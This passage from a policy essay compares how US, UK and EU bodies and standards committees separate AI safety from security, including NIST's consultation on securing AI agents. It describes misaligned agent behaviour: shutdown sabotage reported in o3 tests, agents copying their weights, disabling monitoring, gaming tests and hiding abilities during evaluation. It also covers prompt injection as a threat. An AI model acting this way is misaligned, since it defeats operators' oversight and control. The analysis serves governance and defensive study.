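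President Trump took a narrower approach in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), signed on 2 June. It lets developers voluntarily give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Officials use a classified process to measure models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and decide which are covered. A model would not be covered for being excellent at designing pathogens or for often deceiving its developers.

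The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes the final decision on which models to cover. The NSA handles electronic intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks. The director only has to consult the Commerce Department, which acts through NIST. Even that requirement was a late addition, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. BGR also reports that a May draft would have allowed 90 days of access, while some in the industry wanted 14.

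The order names theft of American intellectual property, outside threats to computer systems, and criminals who use AI to break into them. It directs the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting anyone who uses AI in this way, including by "employing AI agents" to obtain data unlawfully. That wording refers to agents that somebody has employed for that purpose, and the order has no provision for an agent that breaks in without being asked. It mentions neither safety nor misalignment.

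Trump could have kept the same cyber focus whatever the institute was called. He gave most of the work to the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and much of the order concerns repairing vulnerable government systems. A developer worried that its model may be misaligned could still approach CAISI through a voluntary agreement, but the new framework gives it no particular reason to.

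### A third name, and a category for rogue agents

The American centre changed its name again in 2026. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) reports that Trump officially renamed AI "Super Intelligence" in September. Government agencies had to use the phrase even for AI that was not superhuman. *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* (Dinner, 2026) reports that top NASA officials pressed staff to change communications and digital systems quickly.

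By mid-October, CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The remit on NIST's page for the center is almost identical to the one Lutnick announced in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

Yet within that remit the centre produced a document about harm with no attacker. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) introduces the "SI control incident", in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise limits set by its operator. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. If an agent obeys a malicious instruction planted by an attacker, its actions count as instructed and the definition does not apply.

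The agencies distinguish this from a cybersecurity incident using something like the direction test. An AI system is the source of a control incident, while a computer system or its information is the target of a cybersecurity incident. One event can be both. If an agent breaks into a server without being instructed to, its operator has a control incident and the server's owner has a cybersecurity incident. This classifies the break-in more clearly than either test does alone. Other control incidents involve no hacking, such as an agent making unauthorised payments or moving machinery in ways its operator had forbidden.

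The recommended measures mostly restrict the agent. Developers should limit its access to what its task requires, keep a strict list of the network addresses it can reach, and be able to shut it down quickly. Some measures focus on adversaries. Developers should expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses frequently, and should have people and AI systems attack the controls before relying on them. They should also watch for ways an agent could copy its own weights. The recommendation to give the agent clear instructions about its task is a reliability measure.

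None of the ten headings concerns training the model to behave differently. The heading on recovery after an incident covers checking and strengthening containment before the agent resumes work. This fits the suspicion that security agencies handle misaligned AI with the tools they use against intruders. The guide's subject also explains much of this, since a guide to managing incidents will naturally emphasise detection and containment, and the agencies based this one on NIST's existing cybersecurity guidance. Its advice is also voluntary.

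### Narrowing, continuity and political cover

Many observers saw the new names as a retreat. Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece listed by the Harvard Kennedy School, called the American change a "pivot between two competing visions", from one that emphasised long-term risk and public accountability to one that put innovation, speed and global competition first. Carvao's description fits Lutnick's statement and the executive order well, but the 2024 taskforce shows that national security already mattered a great deal under the old name.

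In Britain, Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'* predicted that the institute would abandon bias, free speech and "the risks of AI" for cybersecurity and crime. The institute's research agenda showed three months later that the prediction was right about bias and free speech but wrong about "the risks of AI". AI Now, a research institute critical of the AI industry, had a different objection, which alignment research does not answer. It saw the British institute's partnership with the defence ministry's laboratory as a turn towards using frontier AI in defence, and warned that such systems have cyber vulnerabilities that could threaten national security.

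Others thought little had changed. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, who welcomed the "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Carson pointed to CAISI's work on security vulnerabilities and model evaluation, and asked lawmakers to give it enough money and authority. His group had an interest in presenting the centre as something both parties could support. If "core mission" means testing models for dangerous capabilities, the record supports him, but he did not mention misalignment.

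There was also a political case for "security", although its supporters seldom made it openly. Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* (February 2025) quotes Chris Sestito, head of the security company HiddenLayer, who feared that people would come to see AI safety as a censorship issue, as they had with social media moderation. "Security" avoids that association and appeals to politicians who care about defence. Sestito did not recommend the switch, and he doubted that the new names would matter much because he thought existing policy was largely ineffective.

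The British experience is consistent with this idea. The institute dropped bias and free speech, the subjects most likely to start an argument about censorship, but kept funding research into misaligned AI as a threat to "our collective security". In the United States, the Action Plan justified interpretability and control research by its value to defence. Neither case shows that officials chose the word "security" to protect the research. The executive order shows that the word offers little protection when the people using it are thinking only of cyberattacks.

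## How does EU law divide safety from security?

EU law gives safety and security separate roles. The AI Act covers failures and attacks in different paragraphs, and the 2025 code of practice for the most advanced models has one commitment on safety mitigations and another on security mitigations. Companies that follow the code must assess misalignment as a safety risk, but the firmest instructions for containing a misaligned model are in the security part, where the drafters treat the model as a possible hostile insider.

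### A law about products

The law professor Smuha, in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, calls the AI Act "product safety legislation at heart". Lawmakers treated AI systems as products to be made safe by common European rules, with stricter rules for riskier systems. They defined risk, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, the way safety engineers do.

The term "safety component" helps decide which AI systems count as high-risk. A part of a product qualifies if it performs a safety function, or if its failure would endanger people's health, safety or property. The European Commission's *High-risk AI in regulated products* gives the example of an AI system that times a lift's doors and detects obstacles. It qualifies even though the manufacturer may only want the lift to run efficiently, because a malfunction could injure a passenger. An AI system that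 recommends music in a toy does not qualify. A system that qualifies is high-risk only if the product also needs an assessment by an outside body.

This definition covers harm without an attacker, but only harm to people or property, so it suits lift doors much better than a chatbot that deceives its developer.

In July 2026 the EU narrowed the definition of a safety component through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Lawmakers thought the old wording could make too many systems high-risk, so they specified that a system has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) explains that systems that only assist users or improve performance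 can fall outside the high-risk rules if their failure poses no such risk. The lift doors should therefore still be covered. The narrower definition applies from August 2028, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation narrowing the scope of the safety component*.

### Failure and attack in Article 15

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure against cyberattacks. Paragraph 4 covers errors, faults and inconsistencies in a system or its surroundings. It suggests backups and fail-safe plans, and requires providers to deal with feedback loops, in which a system learns from its own biased outputs. Paragraph 5 covers "unauthorised third parties" who exploit a system's vulnerabilities, for example by poisoning its training data or designing inputs that make it fail.

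The law in effect uses the intent test to separate the two paragraphs. Paragraph 4 applies if dust on a sensor stops the lift from noticing a passenger's arm, while paragraph 5 applies if someone has planted doctored images in the training data so that the lift ignores certain passengers.

A misaligned system fits neither paragraph well. It is not a third party, so paragraph 5 does not obviously apply. Its misalignment might count as a fault under paragraph 4, but a backup running the same model with the same aims would be of little use, and a fail-safe plan would help more.

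Critics disagree about whether EU officials separate the two ideas too little or too much. *For Policy's Sake*, a post by a lawyer, complains that regulators group safety and security together, and might treat adversarial testing as purely a security matter even when its purpose is to protect people. The lawyer adds in a comment that most policymakers they have talked to "think that alignment is some sort of security ideal". Yet the lawyer overlooks paragraph 4 of Article 15 in describing the article as a set of core security obligations.

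Some legal scholars object to how the EU's AI Act separates robustness from cybersecurity. OwnYourAI's *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, a company's summary of an academic paper, reports that the Act uses the two terms inconsistently. OwnYourAI also calls the split in Article 15 artificial, because the EU's older Cybersecurity Act covers both intentional and unintentional threats. The AI Act therefore uses "cybersecurity" more narrowly than the Cybersecurity Act does.

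None of this binds companies yet. Lawmakers used the Omnibus to postpone the high-risk obligations, partly because technical standards were late. The obligations will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

### Systemic risk and human intent

The Act has separate rules for the most powerful general-purpose models, and these depend on "systemic risk". In the European Commission's text, a risk is systemic if it meets three conditions:

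- It is specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
- It can spread at scale through the businesses that build on the models.

The definition lists safety and public security together and does not depend on anyone's intentions. The Act is more explicit in its recitals, the introductory passages that explain a law's purpose. *Recital 110* lists intentional misuse alongside "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", and also mentions models that copy themselves or train other models. The Act therefore recognises misalignment as a possible source of systemic risk and distinguishes it from misuse, although recitals do not impose duties of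 their own.

### Four risks that every signatory must assess

The duties themselves are brief, so the Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of a voluntary code that shows companies how to comply. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, cover models with systemic risk in a chapter called "Safety and Security". It is officially available only in English, so no official translator has had to find two words for the title. A company that follows the chapter goes through these steps before it releases a model:

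1. It identifies the systemic risks and writes scenarios for how each might occur.
2. It tests the model and estimates the probability and severity of each harm.
3. It decides whether the risks are acceptable, leaving a safety margin.
4. If they are not, it holds the model back or adds mitigations, and then assesses the risks again.
5. It reports its results and its reasons for going ahead to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

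Every signatory has to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The drafters describe the weapons and cyber risks mainly as help for malicious people, but also include nuclear and biological accidents. The causes they list for loss of control include misalignment, deception, self-replication and a model's resistance to having its goals changed, none of which requires an attacker.

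*Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*, sent to the responsible commissioner in March 2025, objected that the draft code confused the capabilities that bring a model under the rules with the risks the model poses to society. It asked the commissioner to reject any code that failed to protect health, safety, fundamental rights and democracy. The final version requires companies to consider risks to fundamental rights when they draw up their own lists of risks, but discrimination and privacy are not among the four compulsory risks.

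Samwald and colleagues deliberately avoided some security vocabulary in the assessment. They call the study of how harm might occur "risk modelling" because "threat modelling" has a specific meaning in cybersecurity. Their definition of deception includes a model detecting that it is being evaluated and underperforming, and testers must use methods that minimise this risk. Companies must also run open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour and, with some exceptions, bring in independent evaluators.

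The assessment is weaker where a company sets its limits. For each of the four risks, the company must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do. It may also consider the model's "propensities", meaning what the model tends to do, but it does not have to. Misalignment is one of these propensities, so a company could set its tiers for loss of control without measuring misalignment. This is defensible while models cannot escape, since a model's aims matter less if it cannot act on them, but it becomes harder to justify as models improve.

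### What counts as a safety mitigation

Under the safety commitment, companies choose appropriate mitigations. Samwald and colleagues give eight examples, including filtering the training data, monitoring inputs and outputs, training the model to refuse certain requests, and releasing it to a few users first. They also suggest ways to make a model's written reasoning easier to follow and to defend against a model that can undermine its other safeguards.

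The Code also requires safety mitigations to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaks or attempts to retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Weapons advice is therefore a safety matter under the Code even when the user is malicious, though it would be a security matter if risks were sorted by intent.

Lawmakers used "safety" in the same broad way in the 2026 Omnibus, which bans certain AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. If a system is not intended for this purpose, its provider can avoid the ban by having adequate "technical safety measures", which must account for users who try to get round them.

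### The model as an insider

The security commitment is narrower. It covers cybersecurity for models and the physical infrastructure that holds them, to prevent theft and unauthorised release or access. Each company must write a "Security Goal" naming the threat actors it intends to resist. Samwald and colleagues require the goal to cover at least two groups.

One threat is outsiders who do not work for a state. The drafters describe a team roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals, with several months, a budget of up to €1 million and major cyberattack infrastructure already in place, but no access to the company. They do not name foreign intelligence services, which would be more dangerous, although companies also have to consider "other expected threat actors".

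The other group is insiders. The drafters define insider threats as hostile operations by "humans, AI models, and/or AI systems" with access to sensitive resources. Their examples range from disgruntled employees to a model that smuggles out its own weights. They also count accidental leaks as insider threats, though these are not hostile. In the rules on reporting incidents, they class both the theft of a model's weights and the model's own escape with them as cybersecurity breaches.

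Companies have to take four measures against insiders, or find alternatives that achieve the same objectives:

- Check the backgrounds of staff and contractors who could get access to unreleased weights.
- Train people to recognise and report insider threats.
- Put sandboxes around models to stop them copying themselves out.
- Check training data for signs of tampering.

Only the sandbox is clearly designed with a misaligned model in mind. The first two measures are ordinary precautions against untrustworthy people. To check that the insider defences work, companies must carry out "periodic personnel integrity testing", which would not reveal whether a model could get out of its sandbox. They must also red-team network and physical access, which might reveal this.

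Three months before the final Code appeared, *I’m Sorry Dave* (2025) argued that conventional cybersecurity "cannot be the answer to the problem of AI insiders". The paper proposes that AI experts work with specialists in protective security, who have long studied why trusted people turn against their organisations. The Code includes the idea of an AI insider but draws on little of this expertise beyond background checks and training for human staff.

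The security commitment also exempts models whose weights the company has published, and models less capable than one that anyone can download. This makes sense for theft, because guarding weights that everyone has would be pointless. But a misaligned model whose weights are public could still sabotage its developer's work from inside the company. The safety commitment would still apply, though it has no list of required measures against insiders.

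### Which measures address loss of control?

Samwald and colleagues do not assign particular mitigations to particular risks. The table sorts the main measures that could reduce loss of control.

| Measure | Part of the Code | Status | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour | Risk assessment | Required | Alignment and reliability |
| Tests that minimise deception by the model | Risk assessment | Required | Adversary-focused |
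| Holding back or withdrawing a model | Risk decision | Required if necessary | Restriction |
| Filtering out training data that could cause undesirable tendencies | Safety | Example | Alignment |
| Training that changes the model's behaviour | Safety | Example | Alignment |
| Filtering outputs | Safety | Example | Restriction |
| Defences against a model that undermines its safeguards | Safety | Example | Adversary-focused |
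| Monitoring tools for incidents involving agents | Safety | Example | Reliability |
| Sandboxes against self-copying | Security | Required, or an equivalent | Restriction |
| Checks for tampering with training data | Security | Required, or an equivalent | Adversary-focused |

Companies thus have to test for misaligned behaviour and contain it, but training against it is only a suggestion. Even the suggested training is partly about misuse, since the example given is a model that learns to refuse certain requests. Companies must also give the AI Office a description of the principles they intend the model to follow. Testers can compare the model's behaviour with this description, but the description does not ensure that the model follows the principles.

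Although the drafters define loss of control partly as the inability to shut a model down, their examples of safety mitigations do not include emergency shutdown or human approval. China's TC260 included both in its 2025 framework.

Separating safety from security has kept misalignment from being treated as part of cybersecurity. A company with perfect protection against hackers would still have to show that the risk of losing control of its model was acceptable. But when the drafters specified what to do about a misaligned model, rather than how to assess one, they were most precise about measures that security engineers already use. Their security appendix is detailed enough to specify multi-factor authentication and 256-bit encryption, but there is no equivalent appendix for alignment.

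The state of the science probably explains more of this imbalance than the vocabulary does. Engineers know how to encrypt a file, but nobody can yet prescribe training that reliably gives a model the right aims. The drafters acknowledge that finding the most effective methods "remains an evolving challenge", and leave companies free to adopt better ones. The people who wrote the chapter also matter. One of the chairs was Yoshua Bengio, who led the *International AI Safety Report*. A committee of cybersecurity officials might not have made loss of control one of four compulsory risks.

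### Who signed, and what the Commission can enforce

In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the "Safety and Security" chapter. Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, are not on the list. Companies that have not signed must still obey the Act if it applies to them, but they have to show that they comply in some other way.

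Many signatories may never need the chapter. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs and vice-chairs wrote that they had drafted it for only about five to 15 companies. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the drafters warned that hundreds of models might soon pass this threshold. They wanted the Commission to focus on the most capable models, review the chapter regularly and expand its AI Safety unit to 100 people. They cited Britain's AI Security Institute as an example of how to recruit technical experts.

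The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can investigate suspected violations and fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). It enforces the Act, not the Code, and following the Code does not conclusively prove compliance. Companies have until 2 August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

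The Omnibus strengthened the AI Office without changing how EU law divides safety from security. According to the European Parliament, the office now has sole responsibility, with some exceptions, for AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and it can inspect the company's premises. The office will therefore often supervise both an agent and the model it runs on.

The Commission's powers are less certain before a model's release. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market. By early December 2026 the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that broke out of tests and into other organisations' systems, but had not opened formal investigations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers such cases. Signatories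 of the Code have accepted duties throughout a model's development, but if the Act does not cover these cases, the Commission may have no power to punish a company whose misaligned model first does damage during a test.

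## How do standards bodies classify harm that has no attacker?

The technical standards that EU lawmakers are waiting for come from a system that separated safety from security decades ago. Some committees write standards about failures and others write standards about attacks, and harm with no attacker normally goes to the safety committees. In January 2026, however, CAISI, the American centre for AI standards, treated some of this harm as a security problem. It asked for advice on AI agents that do damage even though nobody has tampered with them, but only when the damage is to information or computer systems.

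### Separate committees for failures and attacks

Most international standards for electronics and computing come from two bodies, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). An IEC subcommittee on industrial control, SC 65A, is responsible for IEC 61508, the basic standard for functional safety. A joint ISO and IEC subcommittee, SC 27, writes the 27000 series on information security.

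The two groups ask for different evidence. Under IEC 61508, engineers judge how much harm a dangerous failure could do and then give the safety function one of four "integrity levels". For equipment in continuous use, the lowest level allows less than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, and the highest less than one per 100 million hours. ISO/IEC 27001 requires an organisation to identify risks to confidentiality, integrity and availability and choose controls for them, but it sets no failure rates.

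Safety engineers use "integrity" to mean the likelihood that a safety function will work when needed, while security engineers use it to mean that nobody has altered the data without authorization.

Failure rates are a better measure of safety for brakes than for language models. By the rule of three, showing that an AI agent meets the lowest level would take about 300,000 hours without a dangerous failure. One agent would have to run for 34 years. Running 1,000 copies at once would take twelve and a half days, but copies of one model may share a fault that the test never triggers.

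ISO and IEC gave AI to another joint subcommittee, SC 42, so AI standards do not have to start from either tradition. SC 42's standard on how organisations manage AI, ISO/IEC 42001, lists safety and security as separate objectives in an annex. Its report on functional safety, TR 5469, discusses using AI inside a safety function and using conventional software to keep an AI system safe. SC 27 took on ISO/IEC 27090, which gives guidance on security threats to AI.

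| Document | Issued by | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | IEC SC 65A | Functional safety of electronic systems | Second edition, 2010 |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | SC 27 | Managing information security | Third edition, 2022 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | SC 42 | Managing AI in an organisation | First edition, 2023 |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | SC 42 | Functional safety and AI | 2024, information only |
| ISO/IEC TS 8200 | SC 42 | How people keep or regain control of automated AI | 2024, technical specification |
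| TS 104 223 | ETSI | Baseline cybersecurity for AI | 2025, later a European standard (EN 304 223) |
| AI Risk Management Framework | NIST | Trustworthy AI in general | 2023, voluntary |

A misaligned model could concern all three subcommittees, as a dangerous failure, an untrustworthy insider or a management problem, but it is not the main subject of any. TS 8200 probably comes closest to addressing loss of control.

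Europe has a similar division. CEN and CENELEC, two of the EU's official standards bodies, have one joint committee for cybersecurity and data protection (JTC 13) and another for AI (JTC 21). When the European Commission requested standards in 2023 to support the AI Act, it listed robustness and cybersecurity separately, as Article 15 of the Act does. JTC 21 did not release a draft for public comment until October 2025, and that draft covered quality management.

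JTC 21 could not simply copy the international standards. The AI Act defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, but SC 42's guidance on AI risk, ISO/IEC 23894, follows an older ISO standard that defines it as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives. Under that definition, a company could manage its risks well and still pay too little attention to harm to people outside it.

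ETSI, the third official European standards body, began with telecommunications. It handles AI in a committee called Securing Artificial Intelligence, and its baseline AI standard is about cybersecurity. China's TC260 is also a cybersecurity committee, but its AI standards cover both accidents and attacks.

### "Safe" and "secure and resilient" at NIST

NIST, the US standards institute that houses CAISI, also initially separated safety from security. Its AI Risk Management Framework lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, including "safe", "secure and resilient", and "valid and reliable" as separate entries.

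In this framework, a safe system does not endanger life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions. A secure system maintains confidentiality, integrity and availability by preventing unauthorised access and use. A resilient system can withstand unexpected events, whether or not they are attacks. A system is valid if it meets the requirements of its intended use, and reliable if it keeps performing as required.

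A misaligned agent could fail on any of these. An agent that pursues something other than its task is not valid for that use, even if it has not yet hurt anyone or broken into anything. On safety, NIST advises being able to shut down or modify a system that departs from its expected behaviour, and tells developers to learn from safety work in transport and healthcare. The 2023 framework would therefore have treated an agent that disobeyed its operator mainly as a matter of safety or validity.

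### What CAISI asked in 2026

NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), which CAISI issued on 8 January, approached the subject from the security side. CAISI was not interested in ordinary software flaws. It wanted advice on three risks that arise because an agent contains a machine-learning model:

- Attacks on the model during training or use. In indirect prompt injection, for example, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the agent will read.
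- Backdoors that somebody has deliberately placed in the model.
- Behaviour by an uncompromised model that nonetheless threatens confidentiality, integrity or availability. CAISI's examples were models that "exhibit specification gaming or otherwise pursue misaligned objectives".

Specification gaming means meeting a goal as literally stated without achieving what was intended, as when a coding agent deletes a failing test instead of fixing the program. NIST's *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*, the announcement that followed four days later, moved data poisoning from attacks to a category of insecure models. It kept uncompromised models separate and described their actions as harming security "even in the absence of adversarial inputs".

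So the centre explicitly included misalignment seven months after it had dropped "safety" from its name. This is evidence against the idea that an institution with a security remit will overlook harm that has no attacker. But CAISI gave the subject little space, and none of NIST's 24 main questions mentions misalignment. The only example of a control inside the model is making it more robust to prompt injection. NIST did not mention training a model to have better aims, though respondents were free to suggest it.

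CAISI itself chose to focus on security. The law it cited as its legal authority covers both the safety of AI systems and their robustness to attack. It also cited the AI Risk Management Framework, but pointed readers to "secure and resilient" rather than "safe" or "valid and reliable". CAISI did mention safety in the request, when it warned that unchecked security risks could affect public safety and discourage people from using agents.

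### What the definition admits

The definition lets investigators classify a harm by asking whether an agent's behaviour threatened a system or the information in it. They don't have to establish whether the agent had a hidden aim, misunderstood its instructions or made a random error, as they would if they sorted harms by intent. The table applies the definition to some examples.

| Case | Does CAISI's definition cover it? |
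|---|---|
| An agent deletes a customer database while tidying up files | Yes: the data are no longer available |
| An agent copies its own weights to an outside server | Yes: it breaches confidentiality |
| An agent switches off monitoring software to finish its work | Yes: it alters a system that it has no authority to alter |
| An agent tells its manager that a failed project is going well | Probably not, unless it also falsifies records |
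| A model hides its abilities during a test | Unclear: the result is misleading, but every system works normally |
| An agent steers a warehouse robot into a worker | Probably not: the harm is physical, and the computers are unaffected |
| A chatbot gives a patient dangerous advice | No: no system is harmed, and the request excludes ordinary chatbots |

Functional safety engineers try to prevent accidents like the one in the warehouse. CAISI asked how agents interact with machinery, so a respondent could have discussed such an accident, but the listed risk is about damage to information and systems.

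The deception cases are a more serious gap. A model that misleads its overseers may do no measurable damage for months, yet the deception might be the best warning of what it will do later. Officials who wait for a breach of confidentiality, integrity or availability will probably learn about the problem late.

An operator may have authorised an agent to change or delete every file. Because only unauthorised changes breach integrity, harmful changes by that agent would not count as a breach. Anthropic and Microsoft complained in their comments that existing definitions of a security incident do not fit an authorised agent that causes harm.

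CAISI also excluded the use of agents to carry out cyberattacks, which NIST covers in separate draft guidance. The request therefore covers an agent that breaks into a server on its own initiative, but not one that does so because a criminal told it to.

### More than 80 replies

Wallsten and Lam (2026) count over 80 substantive comments in *Securing AI Agent Systems*, a summary for the Technology Policy Institute in Washington. Respondents included Google, Amazon, OpenAI, JPMorgan Chase, Lockheed Martin, California's privacy agency and the Japanese national body for SC 42.

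The most common position was that NIST should extend its existing guidance instead of building a new system. Amazon, Microsoft, CSET and many others wanted NIST to add supplements on agents to documents such as the AI Risk Management Framework, the Cybersecurity Framework and SP 800-53, a catalogue of security and privacy controls. This would be quicker than starting again, and companies already know the documents. The effect on harm without an attacker would depend on which document NIST extends, because only the AI framework has separate entries for safety and validity.

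Wallsten and Lam describe a consensus among respondents that indirect prompt injection is the leading threat. Respondents did not trust models to resist it by themselves. Two comments cited research in which attackers who adapted to the defences got past them more than 90% of the time. Perplexity, CrowdStrike and others therefore asked for at least one "deterministic" layer outside the model, meaning ordinary software that follows fixed rules. For example, it could block any payment above $1,000, regardless of the model's output.

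The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops digital identity standards, departed from the consensus. It thought the most pressing threat was people sharing their passwords and access keys with agents. When an agent logs in as its user, nobody can tell from the records which of them did what. The foundation pointed out that this hides unauthorised actions whether they result from prompt injection or the model misbehaving.

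Many of the recommended controls also apply regardless of the cause. The most popular combination was to give agents as few permissions as possible, isolate them and govern what they do as they run. Cognition AI, which makes a coding agent, wanted developers to isolate agents in virtual machines. Containers, a lighter alternative, share the core of the host computer's operating system, so a flaw there could let an agent out. Isolation works the same way whether an attacker directs the agent to escape or the agent finds the flaw by itself. Docusign described an agent that renews a $1 million contract without anyone checking, a mistake that can happen without an attacker and that human approval could prevent.

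Many of the respondents' recommendations would thus limit a misaligned agent, even when the respondents were writing about something else. Anthropic listed three areas of research on threats to agents: prompt injection, poisoning of an agent's stored memory, and compromised tools from suppliers. All three usually involve an attacker. But Anthropic also said it builds models to express uncertainty and pause before important actions, which would also help with mistakes that no attacker caused.

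The mix of respondents probably explains some of the emphasis on attackers. CAISI had invited comments from computer security researchers in particular, and many replies came from companies that sell security or identity products. Wallsten and Lam observe that several companies promoted their own approach to agent identity as the basis for a standard. A request about "AI agent reliability" would presumably have drawn more replies from aviation engineers.

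CAISI's own account is *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (NIST AI 800-5, 2026), by Riggs, Hamin and colleagues. In the abstract, they report wide agreement that agents bring new security threats, that these threats discourage adoption, and that the basic principles of cybersecurity still apply but need adapting. They do not mention misalignment there or distinguish harm caused by uncompromised models from harm caused by attacks. An abstract is a poor guide to a whole report, but it indicates which findings the team thought most important.

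Wallsten and Lam expect a published NIST standard to become a benchmark in negligence cases, government purchasing and insurance, so NIST's choices could matter well beyond the companies that volunteer to follow them. If the standard covered only attacks and breaches, a company could cite its full compliance even after an agent had deceived its customers.

### Agents that are merely unreliable

Researchers at Princeton University expected most respondents to write about attacks and backdoors, so they wrote about uncompromised models. They thought CAISI's two examples, agents that game their instructions and agents with misaligned objectives, were too narrow. They argued that an agent could also threaten a system by behaving differently each time it runs. They reported that larger models can even be less consistent than smaller ones because they have more ways to tackle a task.

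In their example, an airline's agent gets the same refund request five times, grants it three times and refuses it twice. They call this a security vulnerability because the agent enforces access controls and company policies inconsistently. That is a loose use of the term, since nobody has gained access to anything and most people would call the agent unreliable or unfair. A better example is an agent that deletes a live database once in a thousand runs. This threatens availability, as CAISI's definition requires, regardless of what the agent was trying to do.

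The Princeton researchers also warned that mistakes can spread between agents. If one agent gives a wrong answer and three others treat it as fact, the result may be four failures that look independent but have one cause.

For remedies, they went to the safety committees' side of the library:

- IEC 61508 makes the required failure rate depend on how serious a failure would be. An agent that handles payments would have to meet a stricter target than one that helps with internal research.
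- ISO 21448, a standard for cars, deals with harm that occurs although every component works as designed. Agents often fail in this way, with no broken part for an engineer to find.
- DO-178C, which covers aviation software, requires extensive testing to show that a program gives consistent results under specified conditions.
- Probabilistic risk assessment, from nuclear power, separates how likely a failure is from how bad it would be.

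They wanted companies to set reliability thresholds that an agent must meet before it leaves a sandbox, and to repeat the tests regularly. The thresholds should be higher where an agent acts alone than where a person reviews its work. They also suggested a system for staff to report incidents anonymously, like the one in American aviation.

The researchers described SP 800-53 and the AI Risk Management Framework as cybersecurity frameworks that address adversaries but do not fully address failures without an attacker. This is somewhat unfair to both. NIST wrote SP 800-53 to cover human error and natural disasters as well as hostile attacks, and its controls include backups and recovery plans. The AI framework already advises developers to learn from transport safety. But neither framework sets a target for how consistently an agent must behave or provides a standard method of measuring it,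 so the criticism is sound on this point.

Their submission also shows an odd effect of CAISI's wording. The researchers had to describe unreliability as a security threat to bring safety engineering into a consultation on security. In its *Comment on NIST CAISI RFI 2025-0035*, the Box Commons similarly asked NIST to recognise "behavioral safety" as a distinct domain of security. The Box Commons is building a system of credentials for agents and has an interest in the outcome. The broad label still allowed these arguments, but it changed how people worded them.

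### Agents as insiders

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from AI, focused on agents that might actively evade control. Mallah (2026), in *NIST RFI Response*, describes a misaligned agent inside a company as a "synthetic insider threat". The agent has legitimate access, so defences against outsiders do not stop it. It can collect data, passwords and influence through a series of steps that are each permitted.

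Human insiders can do this too, but colleagues may notice when a person becomes secretive or works odd hours. An agent has no social life in which anything could look unusual. Mallah also argues that developers could not leave out the ability to evade monitoring, because an agent that understands an organisation well enough to do complicated work in it can, in principle, understand how the organisation watches its agents.

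Mallah supports the concern with laboratory results, including tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's 2025 model o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. Such experiments show that a model can behave this way in a test, but they don't measure how often it would do so in actual use. Mallah treats the results as a minimum because he expects more capable models to evade control more effectively.

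In his view, existing cybersecurity frameworks have three gaps. They assume that a system has a limited number of ways in and gives predictable outputs. They do not specify whose instructions take priority when a user, a developer and another agent disagree. They also do not cover groups of agents that together produce harmful results even though each agent follows its rules.

Mallah proposes very different tests from Princeton's. To assess the airline's refund agent, the Princeton researchers would repeat and reword requests and count the different outcomes. Mallah would observe the agent covertly for a long period under realistic conditions. He would check whether it gathers more access than its tasks need, tries to survive a shutdown, performs worse when it suspects a test, or systematically shapes what its overseers see. The last check would catch some of the deception that CAISI's definition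 leaves out, because an agent can mislead people using only its authorised access.

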